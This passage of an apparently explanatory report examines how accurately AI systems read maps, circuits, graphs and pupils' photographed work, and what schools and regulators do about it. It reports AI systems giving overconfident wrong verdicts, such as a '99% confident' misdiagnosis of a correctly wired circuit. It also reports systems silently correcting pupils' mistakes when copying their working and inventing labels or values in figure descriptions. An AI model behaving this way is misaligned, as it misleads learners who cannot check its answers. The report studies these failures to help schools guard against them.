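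For a **map**, the list should include the title, date, key, scale and compass direction, followed by the location of each feature, which is easy to leave out. A marine geologist interviewed by Chheda-Kothary and colleagues learned from an AI system that black lines on a map showed subduction zones, where one tectonic plate sinks beneath another. The statement matched the key but didn't give the zones' locations, so a pupil who checked only the key would have missed the omission.

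For a **circuit**, the system should list what each end of every component is joined to, and the pupil can follow the wires with a finger to check. She should check every connection, since one missing wire can change the whole answer. *Seeing vs. Counting* included 48 large diagrams drawn as circuit boards, floor plans, transit maps and desk scenes. A single reading was completely correct for only 13, and adding a rotated copy with close-ups raised this to between 35 and 37.

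If the circuit is real, she can also use a meter to check whether two points are connected, without relying on the photograph. At Oklahoma State, measuring the circuit would have been a better response to ChatGPT's "99% confident" diagnosis than sending a second photograph.

A pupil who photographs her own working has a big advantage because she knows what she wrote. Before asking whether the working is right, she should ask the system to copy it line by line, mistakes included, and then compare the copy with her page. She should look especially for mistakes the system has corrected, as with the repaired sums.

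Typing the important line is even safer, because models rarely correct mistakes in typed equations when reading them. She should also leave out the model solution until she has checked the copy, so that the system can't mistake it for her work. She then still has to check the system's judgement, for instance by substituting her answer into the original equation.

### Blind learners

The procedure depends on looking at the picture, so it doesn't work in this form for a learner who can't see it. A blind pupil can still check the units and arithmetic, but in the graph example those checks all pass.

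Chheda-Kothary and colleagues interviewed five blind or low-vision PhD students and five sighted researchers as they used ChatGPT and Gemini to ask about scientific papers. Figures and tables accounted for 49% of the blind and low-vision participants' questions and 29% of the sighted participants'. The blind and low-vision participants therefore relied on the systems most for the part of the papers they were least able to check. A marine geologist who is legally blind pointed out that a sighted person can easily see when a system has made up numbers, but she would need an accessible version of the document to do the same.

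Missing information was also hard to detect. One blind participant believed that a figure had fewer parts than it did, because the system had described only some of them and the paper's text didn't mention the rest. The systems can also fail to account for a user's blindness. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025), ChatGPT sometimes asked blind users to confirm what was on camera by looking at it.

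Several descriptions of a picture are a better check than one. In *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, Chen, Iyer and Pavel (2025) asked 15 blind or low-vision adults to point out unreliable statements about nine difficult images, including a map and a graph. Participants had a single description for some images and, for others, a summary of where nine descriptions from three models agreed and differed.

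| | One description | Summary of nine |
|---|---|---|
| Statements flagged per image | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Flagged statements that were actually wrong | 7 | 63 |
| False alarms | 5 | 13 |
| Average rating of reliability, out of 7 | 5.8 | 3.9 |

The participants flagged 4.9 times as many statements with the summary, and a smaller share of their flags were false alarms. This doesn't mean they became 4.9 times better at spotting errors, because nine descriptions also contain more mistakes than one. Almost all of the flags (94%) came from noticing an inconsistency, but an error that every model made would have looked like agreement.

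*Ten simple rules for non-visual, reproducible and accessible bioinformatics* (2026) also recommends comparing models, along with asking colleagues, but calls this a workaround rather than a full solution. The AI descriptions its authors had used sometimes included invented labels or gave the wrong range for an axis. A sighted helper who understands the subject can catch such errors. The marine geologist asks her husband, who has a science background, because staff at a disability office may not know which values matter.

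Touch lets a blind learner examine a picture directly. Some of the PhD students printed figures with raised lines, which let a reader feel whether a graph starts above zero. One said that each picture took at least two to three hours to prepare, and *A Systematic Survey on Image Description Techniques for STEM Domains* (2026) describes tactile graphics as expensive and hard to produce in large numbers. Exploring a picture by touch may also make people more careful. *Beyond Being Accurate* (2026) cites a study in which blind participants became more sceptical of AI errors when they explored an image in layers instead of reading a caption.

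For graphs, the most practical substitute is often a table of the data. With entries such as "0 s, 2 m/s" and "4 s, 8 m/s", a blind pupil can complete every step of the procedure using a screen reader, or skip the picture and type in the values. Someone who has the original data or can see the graph must prepare the table, because a table the AI system extracts from the picture may contain the same misreading. *Beyond Alternative Text* (2026) describes a reading tool that keeps descriptions and data prepared by an institution alongside the original document. The tool's developers have not yet tested whether blind readers can use these descriptions and data to check an answer.

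## Do warnings, lessons or tool design make learners check better?

Several kinds of warnings, lessons and design changes make people accept fewer of an AI system's wrong answers, but many of them also make people reject more correct ones. The most encouraging school result comes from a two-hour workshop for pupils aged 13 to 15, although the researchers could not assign pupils to it at random. Only one of the main experiments used photographs, and its participants were adults working online.

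### Warnings that the AI can be wrong

Bo, Kumar and colleagues, in *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, tested a warning in a databases course at a Canadian university in spring 2024. The 199 students first answered a difficult question alone, then could revise their answer with help from a text chatbot based on GPT-4. For some students, the chatbot ended its replies with a reminder such as "Remember to verify this information for your specific problem".

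The chatbot often gave poor advice on this question, so students' average mark fell after they used it, by 0.05 out of 1 with the reminder and 0.14 without. The difference was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Bo, Kumar and colleagues conclude that reminders may reduce over-reliance. That is plausible, but students who ignored the chatbot altogether would also have lost fewer marks, and the experiment did not measure how often students rejected good advice.

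Students' confidence in their answers rose by almost one point on a seven-point scale, although their marks fell. Those who saw the reminder wrote messages averaging 26 words instead of 22, perhaps because they explained more of their thinking.

A trial with medical students found that a warning had no effect. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak and colleagues asked 186 fourth-year students to choose between two diagnoses for each of three written cases. The students then saw a reply, supposedly from ChatGPT, that argued for the diagnosis they hadn't chosen. Those who also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes were about as likely to take its advice as those who didn't. The researchers had deliberately made both diagnoses plausible, so the trial measured how easily students changed their minds, not whether they could catch an error.

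*Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System* (Nagashima, Hladký and Rief) studied 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo who practised algebra with a cartoon fox called Maddox. All the pupils saw a message asking them to read Maddox's hints carefully, and a randomly chosen group also learned that Maddox could make mistakes. The warned pupils asked for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others. The two groups had similar error rates and spent about as long on each step.

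Maddox's hints followed fixed rules and were always correct, so the study can't show whether the warning helped pupils catch mistakes. Some warned pupils may have asked for another hint because they doubted the first. But a pupil who keeps asking the same tutor may come to depend on it more.

Warnings might work better if they say where an AI system tends to fail. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on how people respond to wrong AI answers, and reports that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. It describes a more promising experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, in which people caught more errors after reading where an AI system tended to fail. For a circuit diagram, the equivalent might be "this system often gets crossing wires wrong", which, unlike a general warning, tells a pupil which part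 of the answer to check.

### Expressing uncertainty and writing less

Li and colleagues found that learners reported only about 15% of a chatbot's errors. They then tested two versions of a text chatbot, one that expressed uncertainty in every answer and one that gave shorter answers. Both studies were quasi-experimental.

Learners adopted fewer wrong answers from the chatbot that always sounded unsure, but the effects on learning were mixed. Because it sounded unsure about right and wrong answers alike, learners could not tell from its tone which ones to doubt. Li and colleagues conclude that expressions of uncertainty need to be more credible, and that learners need support to stay engaged when they stop using the chatbot.

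The shorter answers made learners better at detecting errors in logic, possibly because a gap in an argument is easier to see in a short answer. However, the learners did not consult other resources more often. Shorter answers would probably help less with a misread graph, because the explanation's logic can be sound even when the AI has misread the graph.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which phrases like "I'm not sure, but..." made people less likely to accept wrong answers, though the effect depended on the phrasing. Ideally, a chatbot would use such phrases mainly when it was likely to be wrong. The chatbot that was "99% confident" when it misjudged a student's correctly wired circuit fell far short of this.

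### Three designs tested with text and photographs

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three designs in a randomised experiment with 400 online workers in the United States. Each person answered two logic questions from a law school entrance test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in photographs of two jars. They answered first on their own, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers deliberately included as much bad advice as good.

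One group saw plain advice, and another saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. For a third group, the researchers highlighted the words that the model had given a low probability. The fourth group saw the reasoning without the final answer. The table covers only the logic questions where a person's first answer differed from the advice.

| Version of the advice | Switched to wrong advice | Did not switch to right advice |
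|---|---|---|
| Plain | 56% | 34% |
| With a reminder to verify | 44% | 29% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| Without the final answer | 37% | 42% |

People followed wrong advice less often with all three designs, but with highlighting or a missing answer they also seemed to follow right advice less often, though these decreases could be due to chance. Only the reminder clearly made people better at telling right advice from wrong, and the evidence for this was modest (p = 0.04). None of the designs significantly changed how many final answers were correct.

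The reminder's advantage did not clearly carry over to the photographs. If any movement towards the advice counts as following it, people who saw plain advice followed 85% of the unhelpful estimates and ignored 9% of the helpful ones. People who also saw the reminder followed 78% and ignored 9%, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers counted only people who adopted almost exactly the AI's number, the reminder did reduce reliance on unhelpful advice, from 32% to 21%.

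Leaving out the final answer had a larger effect. People then followed 57% of the unhelpful estimates but also ignored 33% of the helpful ones. They had to complete the last step of the calculation themselves to find out the AI's recommendation, and some probably decided it wasn't worth the effort.

These photographs are only a rough substitute for schoolwork. Many of the beans were hidden, so nobody could check the AI's number by looking more carefully, whereas a pupil can see that a line on a graph starts at 2. A reminder to check might therefore help more with a graph, if the pupil knows how to read it.

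Highlighting uncertain words has a different weakness. A model can assign a high probability to a value it has misread, so that value would not be highlighted and a pupil might assume it was correct. In the experiment, people who saw highlighting on the logic questions gained more confidence after wrong decisions about the advice than after right ones.

### Lessons about how AI works and fails

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) randomly assigned 36 Estonian high school students to read one of two texts. One explained how ChatGPT works, showed examples of its mistakes and gave advice on using it. The other was a brief introduction with no such warnings. Students spent an average of 4.3 minutes on the first and 0.9 minutes on the second.

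The students then saw eight written mathematics puzzles with ChatGPT's solutions, four of which were wrong. They could accept each solution or choose their own answer.

| | Brief introduction | Full text |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Right answers rejected | 19.1% | 36.8% |

Students accepted fewer wrong answers, but the fall was small enough that it could be due to chance. They also rejected more right answers, and that rise was statistically significant. With so few students, the study can't rule out a useful benefit. Its results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 27 percentage points in the share of wrong answers accepted to a rise of about 13.

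If these rates applied to a chatbot that was right 95% of the time, the full text would do more harm than good. Out of 1,000 answers, students would accept about 4 fewer wrong ones but reject about 170 more right ones. The harm would probably be smaller in practice, because a student who rejects a right answer may work out the same answer herself. Students in the experiment couldn't do this because the researchers removed ChatGPT's answer from the options.

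Students who rejected a wrong answer had not necessarily found the mistake. Across both groups, students rejected wrong answers 69 times and then chose the right one 22 times (32%). Guessing among the four remaining options would be right 25% of the time.

Other short texts have worked better. Puppart and Aru cite a 2023 experiment by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Puppart and Aru suggest that people may trust a chatbot like ChatGPT differently from the simulated AI systems used in such earlier experiments.

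A longer lesson with practice seems more promising. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) tested a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils learned why a fluent reply can be wrong, discussed common problems in chatbot answers and practised improving prompts in small groups. Two days later, 76 pupils from the workshop and 40 who had not attended it used a text chatbot to solve six written science problems.

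Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Half of these prompts left out important information and tended to produce poor replies, but the researchers did not tell the pupils this.

| Result | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Used a suggested prompt that lacked information | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Used a good suggested prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using a prompt that lacked information | 27.9% | 59.2% |
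| Average score out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The workshop made pupils more selective about which prompts they used, without clearly reducing their use of good ones. Pupils also got better at judging whether the replies were correct. These results are more encouraging than those from the Estonian text, but the percentages aren't directly comparable because using a prompt is a different decision from accepting an answer.

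Timetables determined which classes attended the workshop, so the groups may have differed in science ability. The analysis also left out 27 pupils who attended but missed the test. Scores improved modestly, and pupils could use the chatbot throughout, so the study can't show that they learned more science.

The workshop did not teach pupils to check facts against outside sources. Follow-up questions can improve the reply to an incomplete prompt, but they help less when the chatbot has misread a picture. Clerc and colleagues also found that pupils' answers to questionnaires about their attitudes to AI and their study habits did not predict how well they used the chatbot.

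Wrong AI advice can still mislead people after a much longer course. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomised trial with 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI literacy. They worked through six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Physicians whose suggestions contained deliberate, serious errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those with error-free suggestions. All the physicians had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained ones would have done worse.

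### Practice with planted errors

Another approach is to have students look for mistakes in the answers of a chatbot set up to make them. *LLMs Protégés* (Kucharavy, Vallez and Percia David, 2025) reports a trial of this in an introductory algorithms course for economics and management students in Switzerland. The researchers instructed a text chatbot to say that every algorithm's running time grows in proportion to the size of its input, which is often false. For example, an algorithm that compares every pair of names in a list makes 45 comparisons for 10 names but 190 for 20.

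Students had a week to find a topic that the chatbot got wrong, and could earn bonus points for trying. Of the 75 students, 67 did not take part, three tried but failed, and five found a real error. Not counting the bonus, the grades of those five rose between two exams by 0.72 points on a six-point scale, relative to the students who did not take part. The plausible range was wide, from 0.11 to 1.34 points.

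The paper calculates that the exam's failure rate could fall from 28% to 8% if every student did the same. That estimate is far too optimistic, because it assumes that finding an error caused the improvement and that the whole class could find one. The five students volunteered and may have been studying harder anyway. The instructor who marked the exams also knew which students had succeeded.

Their grades improved across the whole course. Kucharavy and colleagues suggest that searching for the error made them revise every topic, but greater effort in general would produce the same pattern. The study did not measure whether these students accepted fewer wrong AI answers afterwards. In interviews, some of those who had tried and failed said they had assumed the chatbot knew the material better than they did, so looking for errors seemed futile. They thought this even though the instructor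 had told them the chatbot had a gap in its knowledge.

*Beyond the Perfect Assistant* (2026) describes AlgoGPT, a programming tutor that makes such practice a regular part of lessons. In one mode, students give instructions in ordinary language and the tutor writes code with subtle, deliberate mistakes for them to find. A version with pictures would be easy to make. For instance, pupils could get a graph and a description with one wrong value, which they could find only by looking at the graph.

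### Written reasons, highlighting and marks on the picture

*AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested different ways of showing GPT-4's judgements to 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers. Participants judged whether a tutor's written praise for a student was effective, for example because it recognised the student's effort instead of just saying "good job". They saw some cases without AI and others with GPT-4's verdict, sometimes with a written reason, highlighting of the relevant words in the praise, or both. GPT-4's verdicts were right in 80% of cases.

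| What participants saw | Wrong when the AI was wrong | Wrong when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI verdict | 53% | 24% |
| Verdict only | 71% | 17% |
| Verdict and highlighting | 72% | 15% |
| Verdict and written reason | 77% | 14% |
| Verdict, highlighting and reason | 78% | 12% |

Written reasons made people more likely to accept the AI's verdict whether or not it was right, which increased over-reliance and reduced under-reliance. Highlighting had no clear effect on either. The AI did not cause all the errors in the middle column, because people misjudged about half of the cases it got wrong even without seeing its verdict.

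People took longer when they had a reason or highlighting to look at, but neither significantly improved their accuracy. Even with both, they were right only about 75% of the time, less often than the AI alone. The trained tutors followed fewer of the AI's wrong verdicts than the online workers, but also overruled more of its correct ones.

Links to sources have had better results with text. Blanchard and colleagues report that these links reduce reliance on wrong answers, probably because they make checking easier. For a pupil's photograph, the closest equivalent would be for the system to mark where in the picture it read each value.

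Chen and colleagues tested a text version of this idea by highlighting the words that supported the verdict, and it did not help. They also describe a 2023 study by Morrison and colleagues that used pictures. In that study, misleading visual cues were often more persuasive than mistakes in written explanations, and wrong cues of both kinds together could doubly mislead people. People were more likely to question the AI's decision when the visual and written explanations conflicted.

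Marks that a system draws on a picture could therefore make its errors easier or harder to notice. If a system's answer gives a line's starting value as 0 but its box surrounds a starting point at 2, the pupil can see the contradiction immediately. But the mark may make a wrong explanation more convincing if the system marks the wrong wire in a circuit and then describes that wire accurately.

### Answering first and getting hints

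A learner who answers before seeing the AI's answer has something to compare it with. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025) cites research in which people relied less on wrong AI recommendations when a prompt made them think first. Answering first may also help learning. Bo, Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4's explanations of mathematics problems especially helped students who had attempted the problems first.

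However, answering first is not enough by itself. In the experiment with logic questions and jars, everyone answered first, but people given plain advice still switched to wrong advice on the logic questions more than half the time. The students in the databases course also answered first, and their marks fell after they consulted the chatbot. Neither experiment included a group that saw the AI's answer immediately, so they don't measure how much answering first helped.

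Spending longer on the decision isn't a complete solution either. The Estonian students who took longer tended to accept fewer wrong answers but reject more right ones. Longer thinking may have made them more cautious without making them much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Students who already distrusted ChatGPT may also have taken longer because they solved the puzzles themselves.

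*Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* found that students could partly recognise their own over-reliance after a programming task (a moderate correlation of 0.36). Students who over-relied more also tended to trust the chatbot more afterwards (a correlation of 0.44), as one would expect if they had not noticed its mistakes. A prompt to reconsider may therefore have the least effect on students who over-rely heavily.

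Some chatbots have a study mode that offers questions and hints before giving a full answer. One version of the jar experiment similarly withheld the final answer, which reduced reliance on both good and bad advice. In the Turkish trial, students with the hint-giving chatbot avoided the drop in exam scores seen among students with the plain chatbot, but teachers had given the hint-giving chatbot correct solutions. A study mode working from a pupil's photograph has no such solutions unless someone provides them.

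Its hints could therefore contain a reading error. For example, it might wrongly tell a pupil that the line on a velocity-time graph starts at 0, then ask her how to find the acceleration. She could do the rest of the work herself and still get the wrong answer. A better first hint would be to ask her for the velocity at the start of the graph.

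## What should a school settle before learners use such a tool?

A school should test an AI system that reads pictures on images from its own courses, because official approval is weak evidence that the product reads them correctly. England's standards for AI products set no accuracy figure, the EU's accuracy rules for marking systems start only in December 2027, and New York City reviews products for privacy and security. Most of the official rules cover generative AI in general and contain little about pictures. The school also has to decide who is responsible for mistakes and which uses to prohibit.

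### Who is responsible for a wrong answer?

If a system misreads the graph in a homework question and the pupil believes its explanation, it makes sense to hold everyone involved responsible for what they could realistically have prevented. The developer could have measured how often the system misreads graphs. The school chose the product, the teacher could have tried the question beforehand, and the pupil could have looked at the graph again.

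Only the developer can make the system read pictures more accurately, but a school often buys from a different company that has built a tutoring product on the developer's model. In England, the Department for Education's *Generative AI* standards make the company that deals with the school responsible for assuring the whole product, including the parts it bought from others. The school is responsible for choosing the product, deciding which version pupils get and setting the uses it allows, and the teacher is responsible for the tasks.

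New York City's rules, which schools chancellor Kamar Samuels introduces in *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, make teachers responsible for the accuracy of anything they produce with AI, such as a worksheet. This rule doesn't settle who is responsible for a reply that a pupil gets on her own, so a school should decide that and tell pupils whom to ask when an answer looks wrong.

AI companies' notices leave most of the checking to the user. ChatGPT, for instance, has long displayed a warning that it can make mistakes and that users should check important information. This is reasonable advice for an adult who knows the subject, but a pupil who can't read a graph has no obvious way to follow it. General warnings have also had weak effects in experiments.

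Providers also set age limits. In 2025, OpenAI required ChatGPT users to be at least 13 and to have a parent's permission if they were under 18, while Anthropic required users of its Claude app to be adults. Google let younger children use Gemini through parent-managed accounts. Companies change these terms, and school accounts often have different ones, so a school should read the current terms for the exact product. An age limit isn't evidence that the system is accurate on work for that age.

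### Is it fair to make beginners check?

Telling learners to check every answer shifts responsibility for a system's mistakes to the people least able to find them, such as beginners who can't yet read the picture and blind pupils who can't see it. But the developer can test the system on thousands of pictures before release.

A New York coalition that wants a full moratorium has made a similar complaint, accusing the city of treating students as "guinea pigs and unpaid beta testers", according to K-12 Dive.

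One reply is that pupils need to learn how to check these systems because they will use them anyway. Ross (2026), in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean*, argues that schools can control AI on campus but not at home, so they have to teach responsible use. Reading an axis and tracing a circuit are already part of the curriculum, so a pupil who compares an AI description with a diagram is also practising the subject. The French workshop suggests that pupils can get better at judging chatbot answers, though it didn't use pictures.

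The reply is a good reason to teach pupils to check the tool's answers, but not to rely on them to catch its errors. Pupils can practise on graphs they already understand, with a teacher who knows the right answer, so that a missed error does little harm. The same pupils may be unable to spot errors in a topic that is new to them, so they probably need to know the subject before they can check the tool's answers on it.

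### The rules in England and the EU

The Department for Education last updated its product standards in January 2026. They are guidance, aimed mainly at suppliers, and many overlap with legal duties such as data protection. In its training module *Safe use of generative AI in education module 3* (2025), the department tells school staff to follow the standards whenever they use AI.

Several of the standards would help with wrong answers. Suppliers should support their claims with robust and transparent evidence, test new versions before release and have a formal complaints procedure. Products should not flatter users or express unjustified confidence. They should start with hints and show a full solution only after the learner has made a genuine attempt. They should also report to teachers how often pupils ask the system to do their thinking for them.

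A product could meet these standards and still misread a quarter of the circuit diagrams it receives. The tests before release are for safety, and the standard on images is about filtering harmful content. The department's examples of learners handing work over to the tool include clicking to reveal a solution and pasting in text, but not photographing a whole worksheet. A school can fill some of these gaps by asking the supplier how often the product misreads diagrams like the school's own, and which model version that figure applies to.

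AI features can also appear in software that a school already uses. A minister asked about such features in platforms like Google Workspace for Education replied that any use by pupils needs careful assessment (Parallel Parliament, *Primary Education*, 2026). In practice, the school has to do much of that assessment.

The EU AI Act takes a different approach, with the strictest rules for systems that affect a learner's future. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* gives examples:

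| Use | High-risk under the Act? |
|---|---|
| Marking tests or assignments that count towards a final grade | Yes |
| Reports on progress that a teacher uses when deciding grades | Yes |
| Feedback on pronunciation that only the learner uses | No |
| A language app that learners choose to use for informal study | No |

By the same reasoning, a homework app that a pupil uses on her own would probably fall outside the high-risk rules, even if it often misread her photographs. Stan (2026), in *New York bans AI in primary school, three months after Norway did*, describes this as regulating AI used on pupils rather than AI used by them. A school should also be careful about repurposing a tool. If it uses a general chatbot to decide grades, it could take on some of the supplier's legal duties.

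The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the start of these high-risk rules for education to 2 December 2027, 16 months later than originally planned. From then on, suppliers of high-risk systems will have to state each system's accuracy in its instructions. Older systems come under the rules only if their design changes significantly, except that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Commission's guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, the *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), were still a draft in May 2026.

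Organisations that use AI, including schools, must already take measures to support their staff's understanding of it. Before the Omnibus softened this duty, they had to ensure a sufficient level of understanding. The duty does not cover pupils.

The 2023 guidance on generative AI from UNESCO, the UN's education agency, recommends a minimum age of 13 for independent conversations with these systems. It also recommends that institutions check that tools suit their teaching purpose. UNESCO cannot make these recommendations binding on schools.

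### US guidance and the September 2026 restrictions

The US federal government leaves most of these decisions to states and school districts. In July 2025 it told schools they could spend federal grants on AI tools that met existing requirements. In August 2026 the Department of Education wrote that limits on devices in schools are ultimately a local decision, according to K-12 Dive.

States have different policies on AI in schools, and many are still working them out. Stateline's *As AI use in schools grows, lawmakers and districts scramble* (June 2026) described lawmakers and districts as trying to catch up with students and teachers who already used AI. The California Department of Education recommends a "human-first approach" in its guidance and expects AI to support or evaluate new kinds of assessment.

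The country's two largest districts went much further on 2 September 2026. The table draws on the city's policy, the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026) and Mills Rodrigo's *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (2026).

| | New York City | Los Angeles |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | Pre-school to grade 8, nearly 600,000 | All grades, about 378,000 |
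| Restriction | No student-facing generative AI in school | No generative AI on district devices |
| High schools | Two 45-minute lessons on AI and five pilots | Same block as other grades |
| Period | 2026–27 school year | 2026–27 school year |

New York's policy lets staff use approved AI tools to plan lessons, but not to grade work in any year group. The high school pilots are also short. One of them uses a tool called Edia for 20 minutes a week in class and never for homework. Pupils with disabilities keep the assistive technology in their support plans, which matters for those who rely on AI to describe pictures.

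New York City currently reviews tools for data privacy and security. It says it is committed to evaluating how well they teach, but its approval does not guarantee accuracy. A school elsewhere should ask what its district's approval covers before treating it as evidence that a tool reads diagrams accurately.

Klein (2026) explains in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that the restrictions are hard to carry out because companies keep adding AI to ordinary school software. Chalkbeat's *NYC’s new school AI ban explained* (2026) reports that New York was disabling AI features in 38 programs but hadn't named the programs when the policy came out. In Los Angeles, software blocks the tools on student laptops and tablets, according to LAist's *LAUSD students barred from AI use in a surprise to school board* (2026). Neither district can stop pupils from photographing their homework with their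 own phones at home.

Both restrictions are temporary. The same districts blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 and were reconsidering by the following summer. New York expects policy recommendations in April 2027, and a Los Angeles committee is due to make its own by the end of the school year. Norway banned generative AI in primary schools in June 2026.

### Testing the system on the school's own pictures

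A local test can show how often the product misreads the kinds of pictures the school's pupils will send, which a general benchmark can't. Sixty pictures are enough for a useful first look. A science department might use 25 figures from its worksheets and textbooks, 20 pages of pupils' work and 15 phone photographs that are tilted, shadowed or slightly blurred. About half of the pupils' pages should contain mistakes, because one of the main risks is that the tool will approve wrong work.

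The department should choose most of the figures at random from the course. Teachers who pick the ones they remember will probably favour unusual or difficult diagrams, and the results won't reflect an ordinary week. Some pictures that contradict expectations are also worth adding, such as a circuit with a missing wire or a graph that starts above zero. The department should keep their results separate because they will probably make the system look worse than it is in everyday use.

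Teachers should write down the right answers before they see the system's replies, because a fluent explanation can persuade teachers as well as learners. For each picture, they should record the final answer and the important visible facts, such as the value where a line begins. They should also agree on how close a reading must be to count as correct. If a photograph is too blurred to read, the system should ask for a better one, and teachers should count a confident guess as an error even if it happens to be correct.

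The test should copy what a learner would do. A teacher can use a pupil account, upload the picture from a phone and type the kind of question a pupil would ask. If the product switches to a lighter model after a few uploads, the test has to include that model too. The teacher should upload each picture several times, say five, in a new conversation each time so that earlier answers can't influence later ones.

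Counting errors by type makes the results more useful:

| Type of error | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Misread the picture | Ask for a description first, or give pupils the data in a table |
| Read it correctly but reasoned wrongly | Provide worked solutions, or avoid that topic |
| Right answer from a misread picture | Don't use its explanations of such pictures |
| Approved a pupil's mistake | Don't rely on its ticks |
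| Rejected correct work | Let pupils challenge its crosses |
| Guessed at an unreadable photograph | Teach pupils to retake poor photographs |

### What 60 pictures can show

If the system makes no errors on 60 pictures, its true error rate could still be almost 5%. At a 5% error rate, the chance of getting all 60 right would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. The usual convention is to reject an error rate that would produce the observed result less than 5% of the time, so the test rules out rates of 5% and above but almost none below 5%.

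For a quick estimate, a teacher can divide 3 by the number of pictures.

| Pictures, with no errors | Error rate could still be up to about |
|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |

The shortcut is slightly too high for small tests, and it only works when there are no errors at all.

Six errors in 60 pictures is an observed rate of 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 4% to 21%. If it were just under 4%, six or more errors would occur only about one time in 40, and six or fewer would be equally rare if it were nearly 21%. For a class of 30 pupils who each send five pictures a week, this range means about 6 to 31 wrong answers a week.

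Repeating each picture narrows the range less than it seems to. Five attempts at each of 60 pictures produce 300 answers. Suppose four pictures fail every time and two fail twice, which makes 24 wrong answers, or 8%. If the 300 results were unrelated, the range would be about 5% to 12%. But 20 of the 24 errors come from four pictures, so the department should keep the wider range for a test of 60 pictures. The repeats are still useful because they separate errors that a pupil might notice by asking again from those she would get every time.

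Splitting the pictures into groups also makes each result less certain, because each group has fewer pictures. If the system catches the mistake on all 10 faulty pages of pupils' work in the test, it could still miss the mistake on as many as a quarter of such pages in later use (95% upper limit, 1 − 0.05^(1/10) = 26%). A department that mainly wants feedback on pupils' work should therefore collect many more faulty pages for the test.

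The same caution applies when a school compares two products. Suppose one fails on three pictures and the other fails on the same three plus three more. The second has twice as many failures, but the products differ on only three pictures. If they were equally good, all three differences would still favour the same product a quarter of the time. This isn't a clear win for the first product, so the school would be better off testing more pictures or choosing on price or privacy.

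### Sorting uses by consequence

An acceptable error rate depends on what a wrong answer would do and how soon someone would notice it. A school can allow some uses after a modest test and rule out others whatever the result.

| Use | What a misreading could cause | Before allowing it |
|---|---|---|
| Practice with an answer key | Wasted time or confusion | Test the product and give every pupil the key |
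| First learning of a topic | A false belief that lasts | Have a teacher try the actual pictures first |
| Marking that counts | An unfair grade | Have a person decide the mark and offer an appeal |
| Laboratory or field work | An injury | Don't let it identify anything or judge what is safe |

Practice is the safest use of the tool because pupils can check each result against the answer key. They could still copy the working without trying the question, so a teacher may want to see an attempt first.

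Using the tool to learn a topic for the first time needs more care, even though a mistake has no dramatic effect. The pupil has little knowledge to check the answer against and may build later work on the mistake. If the whole class will study the same five diagrams, the teacher can run each one through the tool several times beforehand and give pupils a correct description of any it misreads. This takes much less work than checking every conversation afterwards.

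Marking that counts can affect a pupil's choice of course or university, and even the best recent systems make errors on individual pages. The person who makes the final decision should look at the pupil's page as well as the system's summary, since the summary may contain the misreading. Pupils also need to see how the system read their work so that they can explain any errors in an appeal.

### Laboratory and field work

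In a laboratory, a small reading error can be dangerous. If a system misses the decimal point on an acid label and reads "1.0 M" as "10 M", the acid appears ten times stronger than it is. If it reads "10 M" as "1.0 M", a pupil could handle concentrated acid without proper protection. These systems read most printed text very well, but a stained or curved label is harder to read than a clean page.

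Mistakes about circuits and specimens can also be dangerous. ChatGPT's mistakes about wiring mainly wasted the Oklahoma students' time, but similar mistakes with mains electricity could cause a shock or a fire. On a field trip, a pupil might photograph a berry or a mushroom and ask whether it is safe to eat. Some poisonous species look very much like edible ones, and the feature that separates them may be underground or outside the photograph.

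Most direct tests of AI systems on laboratory safety used older models. In *LabSafety Bench*, which Zhou and colleagues first released in 2024 and later expanded, no model was more than 70% accurate at identifying hazards in realistic laboratory situations. Some of the benchmark's multiple-choice questions include pictures, but these situations were described in writing, so the result doesn't measure how well a system would spot a hazard in a photograph. Newer models would probably do better, but even a system with complete information about chemical hazards could give the wrong safety advice if it misread the name on a bottle.

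A school can't solve this problem by testing the system. To show that it misreads fewer than 1 in 1,000 labels, the school would have to test it on about 3,000 pictures without a single error, and even then the result would apply only to similar labels and that version of the model. The simplest rule is that pupils may not use the system to decide whether something is safe to touch, taste, mix or switch on. They should read the label themselves, follow the teacher's written instructions and ask an adult if anything is unclear.

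The rule can be that pupils act on the system's warnings but not on its reassurances. If the system labels a bottle as possibly dangerous, a pupil should stop and ask, because a false alarm takes only a minute to clear up. She should ignore a "harmless" label and check the bottle in the usual way.

### Personal data in photographs

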